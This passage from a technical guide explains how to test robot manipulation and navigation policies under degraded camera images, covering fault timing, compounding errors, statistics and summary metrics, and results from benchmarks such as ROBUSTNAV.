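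Step 5 also involves choosing how many actions the robot executes between images. Many VLAs return a *chunk* of actions and execute several of them before they receive another image, so a fault that begins partway through a chunk has no effect until the next image. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced sudden changes in the middle of simulated tasks. Depending on the policy, the robot executed between two and seven leftover actions on average before it received an image of the changed scene. The interval between images also affects the score. One VLA, X-VLA, succeeded in 10.8% of the changed episodes when it received an image every two actions, and in 39.2% when it received one every sixteen. The tester should therefore use the developer's interval at every severity level and report it.

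### Which inputs to degrade

Lee, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) used a design worth copying in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*. They tested two VLAs, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks. They used five faults at level 5 of the LIBERO-Plus scale, with 20 starting states per task, or 200 episodes per fault. Each episode began with clean images. The fault started at a random time between 30% and 70% of the length of a clean run from the same starting state, and lasted until the episode ended. It affected both the scene camera and the wrist camera, but not the joint readings or the instruction.

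LIBERO-Plus itself corrupts only the scene camera. Lee and colleagues argued that a change in the scene, such as different lighting, affects every camera, but they also tested SmolVLA with the wrist camera uncorrupted.

| SmolVLA, episodes that succeeded (%) | Both cameras corrupted | Scene camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 39.0 |
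| Glass blur | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 43.9 | 54.0 |

SmolVLA's success rate on clean images was 71.5%, so leaving the wrist camera clean removes more than a third of the average loss in success rate. Motion blur looks almost harmless in that setup. With both cameras corrupted, GR00T N1.7 averaged 58.7%, compared with 81.5% on clean images. Its 78.0% success rate in fog was much better than SmolVLA's, but its 40.0% under glass blur was worse.

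Which cameras to corrupt depends on the fault. Darkness affects both cameras, while a smear of grease usually affects one. For faults that affect one camera, the tester should corrupt each camera in turn, because policies differ in which one they rely on more. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in 2.2% of episodes without the wrist view and in 43.3% without the scene view. LaWAM, which also learns to predict how the scene will change, relied more on the scene view, succeeding in 35.0% of episodes without the wrist view and in 0.9% without the scene view.

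Keeping the joint readings clean is realistic for most camera faults, and it means that any drop in performance comes from vision. Blurring the colour image but not the depth image simulates a fault in the colour camera only. Real fog would also affect many depth sensors, so a robot that receives perfect distances through thick simulated fog will probably score too well.

Some policies also keep earlier images in memory. Images from before the fault should stay clean, and the program should corrupt each later image once, when the camera captures it, and store the result. Code that filters the whole memory at every decision also corrupts the images from before the fault. It may add new noise to the same stored image each time, even though a real camera's saved images would not change.

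### From one frame to the next

The policy receives the image c(x(t), s, ξ(t)), where ξ(t) is the random part of the corruption, such as the pattern of noise or the position of raindrops. The tester can draw a new ξ for every frame to simulate electronic noise, which changes from frame to frame, or hold one for the whole episode to simulate dead pixels or dirt on the lens, which stay in place.

Drawing new noise during an episode, instead of keeping one pattern throughout, can make the test easier or harder. Suppose noise shifts the policy's estimate of a cup's position by about 8 mm in a random direction. If the noise changes with each frame and the policy effectively averages over 16 frames, the typical error falls to 8/√16 = 2 mm, whereas with a fixed pattern it stays at 8 mm. Redrawing makes the test harder when a single bad pattern can ruin the task. Suppose one pattern in ten causes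 such a mistake, and an episode has 20 decisions. With one pattern held throughout, 90% of episodes succeed. With a new pattern at each decision, only 0.9^20, or about 12%, succeed.

Real conditions often persist for a while and then change. Fang and colleagues built a test suite that imitates this with seven faults, including rain, haze, motion blur and low light. At each step the current fault has an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasts five steps on average, and its severity drifts a little while it lasts. Noise, particle positions and blur direction change with every frame. Changing the blur direction that often is questionable, since a camera sweeping left produces blur in much the same direction for many frames.

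The agents did somewhat worse when the fault changed during an episode than when one fault lasted the whole episode. DreamerV3, an agent trained by trial and error, averaged 769 on clean images, 594 with fixed faults and 562 with switching faults. FTR, a method that adapts to its surroundings during use, fell from 376 with fixed faults to 316 with switching faults.

Fang and colleagues gave each episode its own random seed, to test every method on the same sequence of faults. The code should set the seed only once per episode. Saxena and colleagues fixed the seed for each image in their work with photographs, but doing this in a loop can produce identical noise in every frame if the code resets the same seed each time.

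### When the fault begins

In the simplest sweep, the fault is present from the first image. This suits a robot that starts work in fog or with a dirty lens. To simulate a lamp failing or a splash on the lens during the task, the tester introduces the fault at a later time t*, so the severity is 0 before t* and s from then on.

Lee and colleagues varied the timing for SmolVLA while keeping the five faults at level 5. A "replan" in the table is one round of receiving an image and predicting new actions.

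| When the fault was present | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 71.5 |
| From the first image | 32.5 |
| Growing to full strength over the first eight replans | 37.6 |
| From 10% of the way through a clean run | 33.5 |
| From 25% | 40.0 |
| From 50% | 45.1 |
| From 75% | 53.9 |
| For eight replans only, from a random point at 30–70% | 57.2 |

Changing only when the fault begins raises retention from 45%, for a fault present from the start, to 75%, for one that begins three-quarters of the way through the run. The effect is largest for Gaussian blur, where success was 3.5% when the blur was present from the start and 25.0% when it began at a random point mid-run. A robot that has already picked up the object when the blur begins has less left to do. To isolate the effect of severity, the tester should give each starting state one fault onset time, t*, and use it at every severity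 level.

Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on when the fault begins. Lee and colleagues designed their test for SALT, a method that adjusts the policy during the episode, using the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk as its target. When a fault has just begun, that part is still based on a clean image. SALT raised SmolVLA's success rate by 16.5 percentage points when the fault began at 10% of a clean run. When the fault was present from the first image, SALT had no clean actions to learn from, and the success rate barely changed (32.5% without SALT and 32.9% with it).

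The tester can also start the corruption at an event in the task rather than at a set time. *LIBERO-MAX* introduces its changes when the gripper first comes near the relevant object. It also replays the clean run's actions up to that moment, so the two runs in each pair are identical until the change. Across 14 policies, sensor noise that began at this point lowered success rates by 17 to 68 percentage points. Timing also affected results when the camera position changed. π0.5 succeeded in 79.5% of episodes with the original view, 51.3% with the new view from the start and 55.3% when the view changed mid-task. The corresponding figures for X-VLA were 68.2%, 1.3% and 12.4%.

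The harm a fault does depends on the stage of the task as well as the time remaining. In *LIBERO-VPro*, brief corruption did less harm during the grasp than while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or preparing to put it down. A tester can start faults at random times to average over these stages, or at a chosen stage to help find a weak point. Either way, the tester should still include episodes that end before the fault begins, and report how many there were.

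Lee and colleagues also ran SmolVLA on a real arm, starting the fault about 30% of the way through a normal trial. For the physical faults, an operator switched off the lights or placed a mesh over the overhead camera while the robot paused for three seconds. In a task of putting two toy cats into cups, success fell from 16 of 20 trials to 1 of 20 under either fault. In a task with a drawer, it fell from 10 of 20 to 9 with the lights off and 5 with the mesh. In a third task, the robot stacked blocks successfully in only 4 of 20 trials even under normal conditions, so the success rate had little room to fall. Lee and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a score that gives credit for partial progress.

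### How small errors accumulate

An episode can require hundreds of decisions, and a mistake at any of them may be enough to ruin it. Suppose that there are 200 decisions and that at each one the policy has probability e of making an error from which it can't recover. If the errors are independent, the probability of success is

S = (1 − e)^200.

With e = 0.1%, S is about 82%. With e = 1%, it is about 13%.

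Corrupting the camera feed while the agent acts can make a gradual loss of perception look like a sudden failure. In the following invented example, the error rate doubles with each severity level.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without a fatal error (%) | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Episodes that succeed (%) | 82 | 67 | 45 | 20 | 4 |

In this example, the quality of individual decisions falls by 1.5 percentage points, while task success falls by 78. The policy's vision does not change abruptly around level 3, though an engineer who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it had collapsed there.

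The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate. If the robot executes eight actions for each image it receives, 200 actions need only 25 decisions, and an error rate of 1% per decision gives 78% success. The error rate would probably not stay at 1%, however, because each decision now controls eight actions. The same fault should reduce success more on longer tasks, and SmolVLA's results fit this. With both cameras corrupted from mid-run, it retained 61% of its clean success on the long tasks of LIBERO-10, compared with 82 to 90% on the three other parts of LIBERO. These parts differ in more than length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

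The formula assumes that e is the same at every decision and that errors are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. An error is more likely during a grasp than during a movement through empty space. Errors also cluster, because some starting states are harder than others and a smear on the lens stays in place for the whole episode. Suppose that e is 2% in half of the episodes and zero in the other half. The average is still 1%, but about 51% of episodes succeed, instead of the 13% that the formula predicts. Errors can also make later errors more likely.

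*LIBERO-VPro* includes a clear case of compounding errors. In this test, LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future images, received one real image at the start and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the long tasks.

Recovery works in the other direction. If the policy makes a potentially fatal error with probability e but corrects it with probability r, the formula becomes

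S = (1 − e(1 − r))^200.

With e = 1% and r = 90%, success returns to 82%. A policy that detects when it has missed a cup and tries again can therefore tolerate a high error rate, as long as it has time. But corruption can also impair recovery. If blur leaves e at 1% but lowers r from 90% to 50%, because the policy can no longer detect its misses, success falls from 82% to 37%.

### Why single-step tests are not enough

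Measuring how corruption changes single actions, as Li and colleagues did with still images, takes much less work than running whole episodes, but it can't measure how errors accumulate or how well the agent recovers from them.

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on four navigation models in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*. These models follow written directions through a building and keep a memory of earlier camera images. The researchers blurred part of this memory, starting with the oldest images. In the single-step test, they moved each agent along the correct route and measured how much the blur changed its next action. In the closed-loop test, each agent navigated on its own.

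| Episodes that succeeded (%), by share of memory blurred | 0% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 33.6 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 35.8 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 14.2 |

CorrectNav's actions were quite sensitive to the blur, and became more so as more of the memory was blurred and as the route went on. Yet its success rate fell by only six points when half the memory was blurred, and it did best of the four models when 90% was blurred. All four held up fairly well until about half the memory was blurred, though AwareVLN had lost nine points by then. Makowski and colleagues suggest that the agents make up for a damaged memory by using the written directions and the current image, which was not blurred.

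Makowski and colleagues also point out that AwareVLN's actions were less sensitive than the other models' but its success fell furthest. This second contrast is weaker because AwareVLN and NaVILA, the two models whose sensitivity scores are most comparable, retained almost the same share of their clean success at 90% blur (27% and 28%). Judging by the reported percentages, each setting also had about 134 episodes, so differences of a few points may be chance.

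Accurate single-step predictions don't guarantee success either. Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. The model can be accurate about the moves the agent makes but wrong about the ones that would have reached the goal. In *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) updated such models during tasks with corrupted images or altered objects. Updates that only reduced prediction error raised success by 6.9 points on average. Updates that also favoured predictions of reaching the goal raised it by 13.5 points, although the model's errors on the moves the agent made were not consistently smaller.

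Fang and colleagues used a single-step test to choose which faults to try in full runs. They measured how corruption changed π0.5's error in predicting a real arm's joint positions. Rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed the error by at most 8% even at full strength, while motion blur raised it by up to 134% and low light by up to 117%. When they then ran the arm, motion blur at 0.6 of full strength cut success from 20 of 20 trials to 1 of 20 in one task and 2 of 20 in another. But with simulated low light at 0.9 of full strength, the arm still succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials.

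## Running enough episodes and summarising the curve

Every point on a degradation curve is an estimate from a limited number of episodes. If a robot arm completes its task in 40 of 50 episodes, its observed success rate is 80%, but another 50 episodes from new starting states might produce 36 successes, or 43. This *sampling error* can create a dip in the curve where the policy has no weakness, or hide a real weakness.

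### How uncertain one point is

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true success rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The *Wilson interval* suits success rates well. It contains every possible true rate q for which the observed rate p lies within z standard errors of q. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for q gives the two ends:

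[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

Going from 50 episodes to 200 halves the width of the confidence interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tabulates every possible result from ten trials, gives a Wilson interval of 72–100% for the same result.

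Comparing two rates takes more episodes than estimating one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish true success rates of 60% and 70%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the gap. Few robot experiments come close to that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found 39 papers that stated how many real trials they ran per task or condition, and the most common number was ten. The survey recommends 40 trials per type of disturbance to rank disturbances roughly, and 101 per type, plus 101 undisturbed trials, before claiming that a particular type did harm.

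Simulation makes it practical to run many episodes, but small differences in score can still be noise. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), one version of a policy beat another by 0.51 points over 10,030 LIBERO-Plus scenarios, with a standard error of about 0.7 points on the difference.

### Pairing the episodes

Some starting states are harder than others. If the clean episodes happen to get the easier ones, corruption will look more harmful than it is. Using the same starting states at every severity level and comparing the outcomes pair by pair, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

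Take an invented case of 200 starting states. The agent succeeds from 180 of them on clean images and from 160 at level 2, a drop of 10 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about 10 ± 6.9 points. Now suppose that the tester matches the episodes and finds that b = 22 changed from success to failure and c = 2 changed the other way. The standard error of the drop is then

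√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 2)/200 ≈ 2.3 points,

and the interval shrinks to 10 ± 4.6. An unpaired test would need more than twice as many episodes to be this precise.

The calculation needs b and c, which nobody can recover from two average scores. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined claims of record scores on LIBERO and found that the published averages were enough to establish statistical significance for 19.8% of them. Many of the others may also be real improvements, but readers can't tell without the outcome of each episode.

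Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee an identical simulation. Jiang and colleagues kept the policy, seed and starting state fixed and changed only the CPU. The simulated state diverged in all ten LIBERO tasks they compared, and in five of them the difference reached the camera images and the actions. In one task, a tiny numerical discrepancy at the first step altered the images at step 54 and eventually changed the episode's length. Testers should therefore run all severity levels on the same hardware.

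On a real robot, the tester can match starting states by laying a transparent photograph of the earlier scene over the live camera view. The order of the trials matters too. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting states, then failed all 8 trials from the same states after someone reorganised the laboratory. A tester who had run clean images before the reorganisation and blurred ones after it would have blamed the blur. It is safer to mix the severity levels in random order within each session and to hide the level from the person who scores the trials.

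### Tasks, repeats and training runs

The Wilson interval assumes independent episodes, but episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 100 of the 200 episodes. It may have solved every task half the time, or solved five tasks every time and the other five never. The pooled result is 50% in both cases, with a Wilson interval of 43–57%.

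That interval is misleading in the second case. The agent's score on these ten tasks is almost certain, because its results hardly vary within a task. Its score on other tasks of the same kind is very uncertain, because the test amounts to ten observations, five good and five bad, and the interval for 5 out of 10 is 24–76%. A tester must therefore decide which claim to make. For a claim about the tested tasks only, *SHAPE* (2026) adds up the uncertainty task by task. With T tasks, n episodes per task and a success rate μₜ on task t, the variance of the average is

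V = Σₜ μₜ(1 − μₜ) / (T²n),

and the interval is the average ± 1.96√V. For a claim about new tasks, the tester can use a *bootstrap*: draw ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recompute the average, do this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. With so few tasks the answer is rough, but it does reflect the differences between them.

A decline in average success from 90% to 50% may reflect a general loss of precision, or four tasks that have become impossible. Drawing a faint line for each task behind the average helps show which has happened, though these lines will be noisy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, estimates the uncertainty for a single task at about ±30 points with ten episodes, and recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks.

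Repeating a starting state adds less information than trying a new one. In another part of the shirt-folding test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two policies five times from each of five states. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the states and mostly failed from a fourth. The researchers learned little more from 25 trials per policy than they would have from one trial per state.

A sweep of one trained policy also doesn't show how a policy trained the same way from a different random seed would do. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured this for agents in small grid worlds. Detecting a five-point gap between two types of network took 43 training runs of each type with one evaluation per run, and 36 with four evaluations per run. To claim that a training method makes policies robust, a developer has to train several policies with it.

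### Many corruptions, many chances to be wrong

A sweep with 15 corruptions and five levels contains 75 comparisons with clean images. Even if none of the corruptions had any effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag three or four of them on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison is then tested at the 0.067% level, which takes many more episodes. Researchers need fewer episodes if they choose a few questions in advance, such as whether each corruption does harm at level 3, and treat everything else as a lead to check with new episodes.

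The correction doesn't help with an error that all the comparisons share. Chen and colleagues used one set of 200 clean episodes as the reference for 66 combinations of disturbance and level. This reduces the number of episodes needed, but if the agent did unusually well on the clean set by luck, all 66 drops would look too large. It is therefore worth running extra episodes in the clean condition.

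### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can run 600 episodes for one corruption. Running 100 on clean images and 100 at each of five severity levels uses many of them in conditions where the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and where an error of a few percentage points in the success rate hardly matters.

Starting with a coarse sweep is usually better, say 30 episodes at each of the six settings. A measured success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, but that is precise enough to find a steep drop. If the agent succeeds in 26 of 30 episodes at level 2 and 12 of 30 at level 3, the tester can divide the other 420 episodes equally among levels 2, 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75, with 105 at each. Testing these intermediate levels is only possible for a fault whose strength varies continuously, such as blur width.

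Level 2 may have stood out in the coarse results partly by chance, and pooling those results with the later episodes leaves some of that chance error in the estimate. The most careful option is to use only the later episodes for the headline figure.

Testers should not keep adding episodes until a difference becomes significant, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, the overall chance rises from 5% to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows a look after every trial. The tester first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable false-alarm rate. STEP spreads that rate over the possible stopping points, then calculates how lopsided the tallies of successes between the two policies must be to justify stopping at each one.

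One of their experiments tested a single policy under two conditions, as a comparison of clean and corrupted images does. The policy had to clean up a spill, first with familiar objects and then with an unfamiliar towel and mug. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the familiar objects and 28% with the unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed only 8 of the 50 trials run in each condition to detect the difference. In another experiment, which compared success rates of 59% and 68%, STEP reached no decision after 100 trials of each.

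A sequential test like this can quickly confirm that a severe fault does harm, which leaves more episodes for the severity levels near where performance drops. But it shows only which condition is better, not by how much. If a tester stops after 2 successes in 8 trials, the ordinary 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 7–59%, and that doesn't account for the early stopping. Levels that matter for the shape of the curve therefore need a number of episodes fixed in advance.

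Scoring partial progress can also reduce the number of trials needed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the progress scores, from 0 to 1, for the first and second conditions, and ξ is a weight set from earlier trials. If the first condition is no better than the second, the evidence score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop when it does. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success and failure.

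### Summaries of the curve

A single number makes agents easier to rank, but it discards most of the curve. In an invented example, two agents, A and B, both succeed in 90% of episodes on clean images.

| Success rate (%) | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 85 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 18 |

A hardly suffers until level 2 and then collapses, while B declines steadily. Their average over levels 1 to 5 is the same, 45.6%.

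**Mean corruption error**, the ImageNet-C score, is the average over corruptions of

CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ[1 − SR_f(c, s)] / Σₛ[1 − SR_r(c, s)],

where f is the agent and r the reference. With A as the reference, B scores exactly 100, so the two look identical. The score also depends on the reference. If the reference agent rarely fails under some corruption, the denominator is small, and a few chance failures can change the result a great deal.

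**Retention** at severity s is SR(s)/SR(0), and testers often average it over levels or corruptions. A and B both retain 50.7% on average. Dividing by the clean score removes differences in clean skill, but it also hides how useful the agent is. An agent that falls from 10% to 8% retains 80%, the same as one that falls from 90% to 72%. A low clean score also makes the ratio unstable. Lee and colleagues' arm succeeded in 4 of 20 normal trials of the block-stacking task, so one success more or less under a fault would have changed retention by 25 percentage points. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) averages retention over corruptions and reports success rates beside it because of this floor effect.

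**Area under the curve** is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. For levels s₀ = 0 to s_K,

AUC = Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) × [SR(sᵢ) + SR(sᵢ₊₁)]/2 / s_K,

where i runs from 0 to K − 1. With evenly spaced levels, A scores 54.1% and B 52.8%. Suppose, though, that the five levels stand for blurs 3, 5, 9, 15 and 25 pixels wide. Plotted against pixels, the same results give A 36.6% and B 42.3%, because the two strongest levels now cover most of the axis. The choice of horizontal scale alone has reversed the ranking.

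**Threshold severity** needs a limit, L, fixed before the test. If success first falls below L between levels sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, linear interpolation gives

s* = sᵢ + (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) × [SR(sᵢ) − L] / [SR(sᵢ) − SR(sᵢ₊₁)].

For L = 80%, A's threshold is 2 + 5/45, or about 2.1, and B's is 10/15, or about 0.7. For L = 20%, the order reverses, with A at 3.7 and B at 4.8. The data don't justify the decimal place. A's success rate could fall below 80% anywhere between levels 2 and 3, because nobody tested the levels in between. With 100 episodes per level, A's interval at level 2 would be 77–91%, so the true threshold might lie below level 2. A bootstrap over tasks or starting states gives an interval for the threshold itself. If the curve never reaches the limit, the tester should report "above 5" rather than extrapolate.

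**Worst case** is the lowest success rate over all corruptions and levels, min SR(c, s), which is 5% for A and 18% for B. It depends almost entirely on how strong the tester made the top level. It is also biased downwards, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the true rate for that condition. If an agent's true success rate were 60% under each of 20 corruptions, with 50 episodes each, the lowest observed score would be about 47% on average. Rerunning the worst condition with new episodes removes this bias.

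| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success, levels 1–5 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Mean success, levels 1–3 | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Mean success, levels 3–5 | 18.3% | 31.0% |
| Mean retention, levels 1–5 | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Area under the curve, by level | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Area under the curve, by blur width | 36.6% | 42.3% |
| Severity at which success falls below 80% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Severity at which success falls below 20% | 3.7 | 4.8 |
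| Worst case | 5% | 18% |

The second and third rows show how much an average depends on which levels it includes. A test of levels 3 to 5 only, like Fu and colleagues' blur test, would put B far ahead. Mete and colleagues chose severities for each trained world model based on its performance before any adaptation, and for most models they averaged over four severities. This is reasonable for comparing remedies on one model, but the averages for different models then cover different fault strengths.

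The threshold is the most useful of these summaries to an engineer who can keep the robot out of bad conditions, provided the limit is based on what the job requires and severity is measured in physical units. A would suit a robot that stops work when blur passes level 2. Neither is good at levels 4 and 5, but B is better for a robot that has to keep working through them.

### When to fit a smooth curve

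A fitted curve uses neighbouring levels to steady each noisy point. If success stays high, drops and then levels off, a suitable S-shaped function is

SR(s) = F + (C − F) / (1 + exp((s − m)/w)),

where C is the upper plateau, F the floor, m the midpoint of the drop and w its width. Six points are barely enough to estimate four parameters, so the tester may have to fix C at the clean success rate and F at zero. The fit is worth having when several tested levels lie on the slope. With A's results, almost any steep curve between levels 2 and 3 would fit about equally well.

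A *monotone fit* makes a weaker assumption, that success never rises with severity. Where measured success does rise, the fit replaces the neighbouring values with their average. This is harmless in one of Chen and colleagues' results for π0.5 but not in another. In the harmless case, success went from 74.0% to 75.0% to 74.5% as changes in brightness grew stronger. With 200 episodes per level, those differences are well within sampling error, so a flat line at 74.5% loses nothing.

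When they instead added one, three and then five irrelevant objects to the scene, π0.5's success rate rose from 75.5% to 82.0% to 93.0%. The total rise is nearly five standard errors, and TBD-VLA and GR00T N1.7 also did better with five objects than with one. A monotone fit that doesn't let success rise with the number of objects would turn π0.5's results into a flat line at 83.5% and hide the most surprising thing about them. Whatever the cause, the number of objects doesn't measure how hard these scenes are for the policy.

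Before fitting a curve, the tester should check any large reversal by running new episodes. If the reversal persists, the tester should report it. The plot should show the raw points and their intervals, with or without a fitted curve.

### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following to check a sweep or repeat it:

- The exact version of the policy, any corruptions used in its training, the number of actions it executes between images, and the software and hardware that ran the test.
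- The parameters and measured strength of each severity level, the cameras affected, and when the fault begins.
- The definition of success and the time limit, both written before the first episode.
- The number of successes and episodes at every level, including clean. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of 15 successes in 18 trials against 11 in 17, which leaves an 11% chance that the second policy is actually better. The same percentages from ten times as many trials would settle the matter.
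- The tasks and starting states, how many times each state was repeated, and how closely they resemble the training data.
- Which episodes form pairs, how the random seeds were set and, for a real robot, the dates and order of the trials.
- The type of confidence interval, and whether it applies to the tested tasks or to new ones.
- How many comparisons the tester made, which ones were planned, and the rule for stopping.
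- The whole curve beside any summary, with the summary's formula, the levels it covers and the limit behind any threshold.
- Every reversal, and whether it survived a rerun.
- A description of the common failures.
- A file with the outcome of each episode, so that others can compute the paired comparisons themselves.

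## Results for navigation agents

Researchers have tested navigation agents under degraded vision for longer than robot arms, and most later studies build on the 2021 benchmark ROBUSTNAV. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set two tasks in simulated apartments. In *PointNav*, the agent has to reach a given coordinate, using a position sensor and compass to locate it. In *ObjectNav*, the agent has to find an object of a named type, such as a mug or a television, without a position sensor. The team trained the agents on clean images in 60 apartments and tested them in 15 new ones, over 1,100 PointNav episodes and 1,095 ObjectNav episodes.

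Besides the seven visual faults, the benchmark has four movement faults: a constant error in each step or turn, a random error, a drift to one side, and a motor that can no longer turn the robot one way. The first three left PointNav success above 92%, while the failed motor cut it to 20.6%.

### The same fault in different tasks

The agents process images with ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs and then frozen while the rest of the agent learned to navigate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could therefore test how the same faults affect the same network when it classifies photographs. The table gives their results for agents with a colour camera only. Every fault that has levels is set to level 5, the strongest.

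| Correct or successful (%) | Classifying photographs | PointNav | ObjectNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.8 | 98.8 | 31.1 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 9.0 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 10.6 |
| Spatter (dirt or water on the lens) | 19.7 | 33.6 | 6.8 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| Narrower view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 9.8 |
| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 7.2 |

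Motion blur severely reduces classification accuracy but lowers PointNav success by only three points. Spatter harms classification less than motion blur does, but it harms PointNav far more. Across the seven faults, the rank correlation between classification accuracy and PointNav success is about 0.04, so the classifier's results don't predict how the faults rank by harm to navigation. For ObjectNav, the correlation is about 0.2, but success rates are so low and close together that their order means little.

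Much of the mismatch must come from the task itself, though some could come from the images, since photographs don't look like simulated apartments. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested an object detector trained on simulated indoor images. Its accuracy score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 under spatter and to 6.6 in low light, so the two faults were about equally bad for detection. PointNav success, however, was 33.6% under spatter and 94.4% in low light. A PointNav agent already knows where its goal is and probably uses the camera mainly to find a clear path, which it can still do in a dim room.

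*SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same lesson. It compared a conventional agent with one built from spiking neurons, units that accumulate input and fire only when it passes a threshold. The spiking image network was less accurate than the conventional one on corrupted photographs (31.3% against 34.4%). But on ObjectNav with the ROBUSTNAV faults, the spiking agent retained 40% of its clean success and the conventional agent 27%. The two agents also differed in the part that chooses actions, though swapping in only the spiking image network still raised success under the faults from 8.5% to 9.6%. A gap that small might disappear if both agents were retrained.

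### Levels 3 and 5

ROBUSTNAV's main results are for severity level 5, but the supplement adds level 3, so each curve has three points, counting clean images. In these runs, success on clean images was 99.0% for PointNav and 31.8% for ObjectNav.

| Success (%) | PointNav, level 3 | PointNav, level 5 | ObjectNav, level 3 | ObjectNav, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 98.8 | 96.2 | 18.6 | 10.5 |
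| Low light | 97.5 | 93.4 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Defocus blur | 94.6 | 75.8 | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| Speckle noise | 89.2 | 66.7 | 14.9 | 8.7 |
| Spatter | 38.4 | 34.6 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

Spatter does nearly all its damage to PointNav by level 3, but the table doesn't show where in levels 1 to 3 the drop occurs. Defocus does most of its damage after level 3. An engineer deciding how often to clean a lens would need results for the missing mild levels of spatter, while one setting a focus tolerance could learn something from the levels in the table.

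The supplement also shows that the effects of single faults can be a poor guide to their combined effect. PointNav success was 82.1% with a cracked lens alone and 95.7% with motion blur alone. If each fault had removed the same share of successes together as it did alone, success with both would have been about 79%, but it was 26.0%. For a cracked lens in low light, the same calculation gives 78%, and actual success was 70.2%.

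### How the agents failed

Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted failed actions, which in this simulator mean collisions. The colour-only PointNav agent averaged 2.6 per episode on clean images, 8.6 under speckle noise and 14.6 under defocus blur. Speckle noise caused more failed episodes than defocus blur but fewer collisions, so success rate would rank the two faults in the wrong order for anyone concerned about collision damage.

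Level 5 spatter also reduced the PointNav agent's success more on longer routes. The agent succeeded in 74.9% of episodes whose shortest route was under about 2.3 metres, and in 10.2% of those over 4.4 metres. On clean images, the rates were 99.6% and 97.9%. This is consistent with errors accumulating along the way, though longer routes also tend to have more obstacles.

ObjectNav agents also often declared that they had arrived when they hadn't. The object was out of range or out of view for 62% of the colour-only agent's declarations on clean images, and for 79% under defocus blur. Under blur, the agent was also more likely to keep going when the object was in range. The PointNav agent, with its position sensor, made almost no premature declarations under either of these faults.

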